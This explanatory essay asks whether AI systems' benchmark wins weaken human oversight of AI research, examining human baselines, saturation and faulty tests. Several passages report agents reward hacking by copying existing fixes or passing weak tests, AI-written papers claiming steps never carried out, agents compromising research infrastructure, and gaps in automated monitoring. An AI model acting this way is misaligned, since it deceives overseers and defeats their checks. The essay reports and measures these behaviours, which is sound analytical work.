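# AI that outperforms humans on benchmarks, and human oversight of AI research

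## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score higher than people on many of the tests researchers use to compare the two. The companies that build these systems also use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of systems. How far can people oversee research by systems that outperform them? Human oversight here means people's ability to set the aims of AI work, to know and judge what the systems did, and to stop or reverse that work.

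Specialists disagree widely on the answer. A November 2026 article in *Mother Jones* collected recent warnings from people who work on AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The article also described critics who take AI's capabilities and risks seriously but doubt that a runaway process will follow. Much of this disagreement is about the steps that lead from a test score to a loss of human control, and the first step depends on what a test score is.

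### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. In a simple example with only one task, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to rewrite a program that trains a small AI model so that the program runs as fast as possible. The rewritten program must still pass the same correctness checks. The score is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that took an hour and now takes twenty minutes would score 3. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4.

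The test supports the claim that, with this program and these checks, the later model gets much further than a skilled person does in a working day. The human figure beside the score, called the human baseline, applies only under the conditions in which it was measured. Here it covers four to eight hours of work, so it does not show what the same researcher would reach in a month. A score of 52 also does not mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

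Most benchmarks contain many tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A well-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Random guessing yields 25%. When researchers published the test in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%; by 2025 a later model had reached 90.2%. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI progress, finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

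Other benchmarks grade answers with a program instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, a model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and its repair counts as correct if the project's own tests pass. Benchmark tasks tend to be well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Lee contrasts them with ordinary work, where one task depends on another, goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

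### How developers train a frontier model, and what an agent adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and described productivity gains that came from unreleased models.

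Developers train such a model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training software compares this prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right one more probable. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can reproduce grammar, many facts, several programming languages and common patterns of reasoning. At this point, however, it produces likely continuations of text, which may be wrong answers.

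In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This works best where a program can check the result quickly and reliably, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. Developers can then score enormous numbers of attempts without anyone reading them. There is no comparable check for a judgement about which research project deserves a year of work. For such tasks, developers can collect human ratings, which are slow and expensive, or train a second model to predict those ratings, which introduces its own errors. Even with a good automatic check, a model may learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the intended task, because the reward goes to whatever the check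 accepts. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning thus both favour tasks that are easy to check. Models train most effectively on problems that resemble test problems, so it is unclear how far a high score carries over to work that is harder to check.

A model by itself only turns one piece of text into another. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Software called a harness connects the model to its tools. The model produces a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce the next command. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. The agent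 tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a repair. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two to three days. A chatbot could have suggested settings, but the engineer would have had to try each one. Many agents can also work at once, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

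### The steps of AI research

A researcher might wonder whether a model learns mathematics better when easy problems come before hard ones. The researcher must first choose this question over others, then design an experiment, perhaps by training two small models on the same problems in different orders. The researcher then writes the code, runs it on a cluster and reads the results. If the easy-first model does better, someone must decide whether to use that ordering in the next large training run, which may use a large share of a company's computing power.

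These six steps form a loop, because each result raises further questions. In 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, interviewed AI researchers who described their work in much this way. They said they come up with hypotheses quickly but need more time for implementation. Epoch AI later divided the work of a frontier company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now sorts its agents' work into the same six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

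People keep most of the control over the beginning and end of the research loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still choose what the company researches and which ideas and findings it follows up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text that its agents produced. It is becoming harder to tell whether an idea came from a person or an AI. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. For its successor in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

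In at least one case, AI has done more of the experimental design. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

In the middle of the loop, agents now do much of the work and people direct or review it. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for defects before they merge, but human review has still become a bottleneck. Agents run some parts of experiments better than others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, they succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one. People also need to check results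 carefully, because work that an agent presents as complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

Approval also includes the power to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training runs relied on after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

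### The argument in five premises

The argument that leads from test scores to weaker oversight has five premises:

1. AI systems beat humans on benchmarks.
2. Those scores reflect general ability.
3. That ability extends to AI research.
4. AI research done by AI speeds up progress in AI.
5. Faster and less legible research weakens human oversight.

Research is legible to the extent that people can follow what the agents did and why. The conclusion requires all five premises, and each can hold while the next one fails. For example, the first premise was true of a reading comprehension benchmark, but the second was false. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models exceeded human performance on this benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

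Today's models have a far wider range, which makes the second premise more plausible than it was in 2018, but their abilities remain uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that perform at expert level on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The third premise is therefore a separate claim about where research falls in that uneven profile. A model might write excellent experimental code and still choose poor experiments, and Anthropic reports that its models still have large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

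Whether research by AI speeds up progress depends on what else limits the pace. If coding takes half of a project's time and an agent reduces that to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. In AI research, those limits may include computing power, human review or the choice of questions.

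Published measurements of the overall effect differ. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure at its own laboratory, according to Mother Jones. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

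The fifth premise could fail even if progress accelerates, as long as checking speeds up too. Companies already use AI for part of the checking. Mint reports that one monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Those 50 may be the ones people most need to see if the automated review ranks cases well, but reading them will not show that the review has missed a kind of misconduct entirely.

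## What counts as outperforming humans, and where AI has done it

The first premise of the argument is that AI systems beat humans on benchmarks. Any such claim compares a model's score with a human baseline, which researchers have built in different ways. Some paid crowd workers a few dollars an hour. Others trained one person for the task, pooled the answers of a panel, or scored a program that an expert had written. A model can beat one of these baselines and lose to another on the same questions.

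### Where human baselines come from

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks published in 2019, became a standard test of whether programs understand text. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced where its human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding). For six of the tasks, the benchmark's creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, at $23.75 an hour. Workers practised on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median took the main test. Five workers answered each of 100 randomly chosen questions, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The AI systems answered the whole test set. For BoolQ, a task of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 100 questions that humans answered made up only 3% of that set.

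The human scores for the other four tasks came from earlier papers that used other methods. Workers on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the 4.7-point gap between the workers and the best system. In WiC, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Researchers averaged the scores of individual annotators, which came to about 80%. In RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The human score of 93.6% came from a vote among five people.

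Voting alone can produce a difference of that size. Suppose each of the five people on a panel answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right, which happens with probability 10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.94. A system that scores 90% would therefore beat every member but lose to the panel. Real panels gain less because people tend to get the same ambiguous questions wrong.

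Small samples make human scores uncertain. If people answer a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. People scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 BoolQ questions, so the interval is roughly 83 to 95%. The best system on that task in 2023 scored 92.4%, which is inside that interval, so people might have matched it on a different 100 questions. The first overall lead on SuperGLUE was smaller still. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) reports that the best score at the time was 90.3, half a point above the human baseline.

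SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, shows how time limits and scoring rules can affect the human score. For the first version, from 2016, researchers asked workers to mark the shortest passage that answered each question and advised them to spend two minutes on five questions, or 24 seconds each. The researchers measured human performance by comparing one worker's answer with the others'. A worker who marked one word more than a colleague could lose credit for a correct answer, which probably makes the human score too low. By 2023 the best systems led people by 8.3 points on exact matches. The second version, from 2018, added questions without an answer, gave workers a minute per question and used a majority vote of their answers. On this version, the lead was 4.1 points. Because both the questions and the human procedure changed, it is unclear how much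 of the smaller lead came from harder questions and how much from testing people more fairly.

On longer tasks, whether AI outperforms an expert can depend mainly on the time limit. Deep Origin, a company that makes drug-discovery software, reports in *when last year became ancient history* that an expert working against the clock scored about 33.5% on a benchmark, while an expert without restrictions scored 77.8%. The company's own AI system also scored 33.5% under the time limit, less than half the unrestricted expert's score.

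The number of attempts the model gets also matters. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on repeatedly extending software they wrote themselves, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 31.9% when one success in four attempts was enough. Comparing the 31.9% with the results of people who had one attempt each would favour the model.

A reader can correct for such differences only if the developer reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what field any "experts" came from, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, draws on Wei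 and colleagues (2025) and treats the human comparison as part of what makes a result interpretable. Even if a paper describes the model's settings completely, its claim can be hard to interpret if it gives no human score for a task that calls for one.

### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The best-known human baseline in AI, for the ImageNet competition, comes from one person. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and the annual competition, which began in 2010, used a part of it with 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

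*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) tested people using a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. Untrained people found the task extremely hard, most often because they did not know that the right category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two experts. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. At the average pace of one image a minute, labelling the test images took about 25 hours. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%.

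The first expert's 5.1% error rate became "human-level performance" on ImageNet. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a model error rate of 4.94% and presented it as the first published case of a program surpassing humans in this challenge. The difference of 0.16 percentage points corresponds to two or three images in 1,500. With the formula above, the 95% interval around the annotator's 5.1% runs from about 4.0 to 6.2%, and 4.94% lies near its middle. The model's score is far more precise because it came from a test set of 100,000 images, but the uncertainty in the annotator's score still limits the comparison.

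This interval accounts only for the choice of images, not for how much people differ from one another, which can't be measured by having the same annotator label more images. The second expert's 12.0% suggests that these differences are large and depend heavily on practice. The two experts also made different mistakes. Both were wrong on 2.4% of the 204 images they both labelled, while GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error rate of 4.9% on the same images. The human error rate on ImageNet is thus 12.0% for the less practised expert, 5.1% for the more practised one and 2.4% for the two together.

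Later in 2015, a model called ResNet reached an error rate of 3.57%, which is stronger evidence of machine superiority because it is below the whole interval around 5.1%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, not the earlier model, with passing people first. In 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, about level with the two experts combined, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

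A contestant with a clearly better total score can still do worse on some kinds of image. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors made by the more practised expert and by GoogLeNet. The dataset had more than 120 kinds of dog, and 37% of the expert's errors came from confusing closely related categories. Another 24% arose because the expert did not think of the right category. GoogLeNet rarely confused dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved objects that were very small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem. The expert made no errors of that kind. GoogLeNet also had much more trouble than the expert with colour-filtered photographs, drawings and plush toys. The gap between their scores would therefore have been different on a test with fewer dogs and more drawings. The 2015 paper itself cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human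 vision in general.

### The average person and everyone together

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, has two human baselines, 60% and 100%. A test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, people scored 60% on average, but each task was solved by at least two people, which gives the 100% baseline.

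The two figures are compatible because people solve different puzzles. If five people each solve three out of five puzzles, and two people fail each puzzle, the average score is 60%, but the group together solves all five. A model that solved four would score higher than any one person but lower than the group.

On the real test, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is 30 points above the average person and almost 10 below the pooled result. The pooled result is useful mainly for showing that each puzzle is solvable. The average is the better guide to whether a model would outperform a typical test-taker. For the oversight of AI research, the relevant comparison would be with a team of researchers who have their usual tools and several weeks, and neither figure approximates that.

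Whether AI matches people on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, depends on the harness. The test-taker must work out the rules of small interactive games by playing them, and people can solve every game. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness, well short of parity with people, and at 99.9%, close to parity, with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

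### Contests against the best people

Programming contests avoid many of these difficulties. Contestants are highly skilled, want to win, and have the same problems and the same amount of time as the AI system. In 2025, an OpenAI model took second place in the open-ended optimisation division at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest. It led for most of the ten hours before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the other division, which requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems.

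A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen an optimisation problem meant to favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the division for exact solutions, the system solved all five problems, including two that no person solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best of the twelve human finalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

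Five problems are a tiny sample, but the margin was so large that the sample size hardly matters to that day's result. The system had no internet access, but its harness let it use more computing power on hard problems, and it needed about three hours for one of them. Contest problems also suit AI systems unusually well. Dębiak described the exact-solution problems at these finals as requiring a lot of thought and relatively little programming, and a program can check the answers.

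Results at other contests are similar. In 2024, OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. In 2025, it ranked sixth against 330 people. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems and would have come first.

### Programs as a human baseline

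Some newer benchmarks use an expert's existing work as the human baseline instead of having people take the test. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports such a comparison on 100 scientific coding tasks, without naming the benchmark or the group that ran it. Each task began with a working program. The agent had up to 12 hours to edit or replace the code and could try it on development data. Hidden test cases determined the final score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the expert's solution on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Claude led the expert by more than five points on 72 tasks.

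If we treat the 100 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, the 95% interval around Claude's 86% is about 79 to 93%. The whole interval is well above 50%, so Claude's lead over the expert solutions is unlikely to be luck. The ranking of Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol is much less certain, because their scores differ by five tasks and each system attempted each task only once.

The result does not show that Claude would beat the experts if they took the test. A scientist may stop improving a program once it is accurate enough for the study at hand, whereas the agent had half a day to raise a score. A direct comparison would give the expert the same time and goal. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) notes that an older test, RE-Bench, made such a comparison by giving human experts the same time budget as the agents. *FrontierCS 2* instead measures agents against code that computer scientists released with their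 papers, and derives its pass thresholds from how that code performs.

Beating published work can be valuable even if the experts could have done better, but it is less clear what kind of ability it reflects. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four coding agents on a suite of machine-learning problems from the sciences, and the agents beat the best published result on every benchmark. The study attributes most of the gains to engineering optimisation and fewer to scientific reasoning.

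Small numbers of tasks are still a problem in tests closer to AI research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building parts of AI systems, including the harnesses that other agents run in. Opus 5.5 matched or beat a human baseline on some of these tasks. The harness it built also scored higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, but that lead came from fixing one more bug. The ranking of two other harnesses depended on which model ran in them. With one model, the harness that GPT-6.1 Sol built scored 0.435 and the one that DeepSeek built scored 0.094. With another, they scored 0.072 and 0.366.

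The table compares these results with the human baselines. Time runs from a benchmark's launch to the first known AI score above its human baseline. Annual contests have no such interval because their problems change each year.

| Benchmark and launch | Human baseline | AI result | Time to pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest, 2010 | 5.1% errors, one practised expert | 4.94% in February 2015, 3.57% later that year | About 5 years | Russakovsky and colleagues; *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*; *Introduction to Computer Vision* |
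| SQuAD, first version, 2016 | One crowd worker's answer, compared with others' | Ahead by 2018, by 8.3 points in 2023 | About 2 years | Second Thoughts; Declerck and colleagues |
| SuperGLUE, 2019 | 89.8 points, mostly votes of five crowd workers | 90.3 by spring 2021 | About 2 years | *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 60% for the average person, 100% for all people together | 90.4% in July 2026 | Under 1.5 years for the average; pooled result not passed | The Decoder |
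| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | People can solve every game | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness | Not passed | ARC Prize |
| Olympiad in Informatics | 330 contestants | Sixth place in 2025 | Five people ahead | The Decoder |
| ICPC world finals | Best university team | 12 of 12 problems in 2025, enough for first place | Annual contest | The Decoder |
| AtCoder finals, exact solutions | 4,300 points, best of 12 finalists | 8,300 points in 2026 | Annual contest | The Decoder |
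| 100 scientific coding tasks | One expert solution per task | Better on 86 tasks in late 2026 | Launch date unknown | EconoTimes |

Several current benchmarks could not appear in such a table because they compare models only with one another. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests. One of them is HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The overview lists each test's number of questions, scoring method and weight, but no human scores, so a high place in the index does not by itself show that a model outperforms people.

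### Why benchmarks saturate sooner

Saturating a benchmark is different from outperforming humans on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a saturation index equal to exp(−R²), where R is a normalised measure of how far apart the scores of the five best models are. If the five scores are the same, R is 0 and the index is 1. At R = 1 the index is 0.37, which counts as moderate saturation. Very high saturation begins at 0.9, which requires R to be below about 0.32. The formula doesn't include human scores, so models could bunch together below human level, or pass it long before they bunch together.

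The ImageNet contest ran for seven years and ended two years after the first claim that a system had outperformed people. Stanford HAI finds that tests now saturate within months, which suggests that they are replaced much faster. In version 5.0 of its index, from October 2026, Artificial Analysis has a list of legacy tests that includes GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (a revised version of MMLU), the 2025 edition of AIME (an American mathematics competition) and the full version of Humanity's Last Exam. The company has also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 and FrontierCode 1.1 with version 2.0. Saturation may not explain every replacement, but so many at once show that a test now remains useful for comparing the best models only briefly.

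However, a list of passed benchmarks exaggerates the speed-up. Any test from 2025 that AI had passed by the end of 2026 necessarily lasted less than two years. The list omits tests from 2025 that AI has not passed, some of which may last a decade. In 2023, when AI systems already led on SuperGLUE, people still led by 8 points on XTREME, a test across dozens of languages, and by 33 points on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Counting only the passed tests that year would have suggested that language benchmarks last about two years.

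Part of the acceleration is nonetheless real, and the clearest reason is that developers now test general models instead of systems built for a particular benchmark. The programs that outperformed people on SuperGLUE were specialised for its tasks. ChatGPT, which was not, scored only 58.0 on one SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, where people scored 100 and the best specialised system 99.4. People therefore kept their lead on a new benchmark until some team had built a system for it. Today a developer can run its newest general model on a benchmark the day the benchmark is released. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its contest systems for particular competitions, and The Decoder reports that the company entered the ICPC with a group of general reasoning models.

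Once a test is public, developers can also train on similar material. Opus 5 was the first of the leading models on ARC-AGI-3 to be developed after the test's format was known. The Decoder considers it plausible that Anthropic collected examples of good play in similar puzzles and used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and planning, although Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. This difference would fit training aimed at one kind of puzzle, but it does not show that Anthropic trained on the tasks themselves.

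Using more computing power during the test shortens the interval further. In earlier tests on past AtCoder contests, OpenAI's system had usually solved everything in under an hour. At the 2026 finals, it failed repeatedly on the two hardest problems but kept working until it had solved both. Dębiak observed that AI was past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or couldn't find one at all. A benchmark that looked difficult under a short time limit may prove easy when a model can use extra hours to get more answers right.

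Designers have tried to slow saturation by keeping questions private or avoiding multiple choice. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found no reliable association between these measures and saturation. A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. Size matters partly because of how saturation is defined. Scores of 90% and 94% are statistically indistinguishable on 100 questions but clearly different on 10,000, so a large test can distinguish models that a small one cannot. Benchmarks with known faults were more saturated than others, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9. The study did not establish whether the faults helped models reach high scores or whether older tests had simply had more time to attract criticism.

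Benchmarks are replaced so quickly that long-term progress is hard to measure. As Second Thoughts points out, each new test has its own scale, so scores from successive tests can't be joined into a single curve. Scores could rise from 30% to 90% on last year's test and then drop to 20% on this year's, even if AI improved steadily throughout. METR tries to solve this problem by using the time people need to complete a task as a common scale.

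### Tests on which people still lead

In 2026, AI agents still fell short of published research on many tasks. NatureBench's *Scientific ML Agent Benchmark* takes 90 machine-learning tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and gives agents four hours for each, without web search. In June 2026, each of the ten agents tested matched the published result on at most 47.8% of the tasks and beat it by more than a tenth on at most 17.8%. The comparison favours the human researchers, who had no four-hour limit. It also predates Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer agents may have narrowed the gap.

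The difference from the 86 wins on scientific coding is smaller than it looks, because those agents had three times as long, started with a working program and belonged to a later generation. If conditions can change results this much, neither result supports a general claim about whether AI outperforms published science.

Longer pieces of work are harder for agents. Terminal-Bench-Science contains 70 workflows that scientists took from their own research, and the best agent in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0% of them. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* begin with building a complete system from scratch. The reference solution for one of them, an interpreter for the PHP programming language, has about 37,000 lines of code. The agent must then extend its own work step by step, so poor early decisions can cause trouble later. Opus 5.5, the best agent in November, solved 34.7% of the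 tasks that involved making software faster but only 8.8% of those that involved moving it to a new version.

Low scores like these show that agents fail at work people have done, so humans probably do better on such tests. The size of the human lead is unknown, because the scores don't measure how often a second scientist or programmer would succeed with the same instructions and the same time.

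The same caution applies to a Carnegie Mellon University test on open scientific problems, which Inc. Russia, a business publication, described in late 2026. Ten specialists from American national laboratories supplied 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI systems worked on them with powerful computers, internet access and no time limit, and produced 135 papers. None met all the conditions the specialists had set. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, usually because the paper described steps the system had not carried out.

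GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including some of its own, and was also rated the best author. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases, so the exact number of failures is uncertain. Extra time did not help the weaker systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while Astra's median was 1.3 hours.

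## What a benchmark score shows about general ability

The argument's second premise is that benchmark scores reflect general ability. This depends on whether the scores are accurate and carry over to other work. School exams can fail in both ways. If some pupils saw the paper beforehand, their marks are too high. If a pupil practised one type of question for months, the mark may be accurate, but an employer will learn little from it. Better exam security would solve only the first problem.

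### Errors in the score

SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real bugs, shows how hard it is to score work automatically. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500 as a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on this version rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

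Most of these faults caused the tests to reject correct repairs. In one problem, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the bug report, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests checked all three, but the model received a description of only one.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (82 of 500). If no model could pass them honestly, the highest score a model could honestly reach would be about 84%, only three points above the record. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently, which are the ones to check for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong repairs.

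In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that an incorrect repair passed every test in 28.5% of 49 problems sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Across 134 submissions by frontier models, success rates were 14 percentage points higher on problems with such weak tests than on sound problems that people had rated equally difficult (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5). The two groups may differ in other ways, so wrong repairs may not explain the whole gap. Rajan also found weak tests in 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection that developers can use for reinforcement learning. Training on such tasks rewards some wrong repairs.

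Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also raise scores. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, which many AI developers use for training. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

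OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns for each problem. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. The 31 suspicious solutions are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the entire six-month rise in the record. This suggests that having seen the answers could raise a score by about that much, but the audit did not measure how far scores would fall if the models had never seen them.

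OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the test's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken problems, and human engineers identified 249.

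A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for such a test, because it means the model solved 587 problems when at most 531 are sound, even by the agents' lower count of broken problems. The model must have passed at least 56 broken problems, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or copied the answer.

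*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that sells coding tools and has its own competing model. In 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro problems that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the agent had retrieved the existing fix, for example from the project's history or the public web, which is a form of reward hacking. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the software company Hyrax (2026).

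If the 63% refers to the same run, the agent had looked up answers worth about 55 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could probably have solved many of those problems without help. The original score therefore misrepresented how the agent worked more than what it could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

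Researchers can also measure reward hacking with tasks that cannot be passed honestly. They change a test so that it contradicts the written instructions, and tell the agent that the instructions take priority. An agent that follows the instructions will fail the test, so any agent that passes has cheated.

Tests whose questions have a single exact answer contain errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When an answer key is wrong, only a model that solves the problem correctly loses a point. Such errors therefore lower the scores of strong models most and make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

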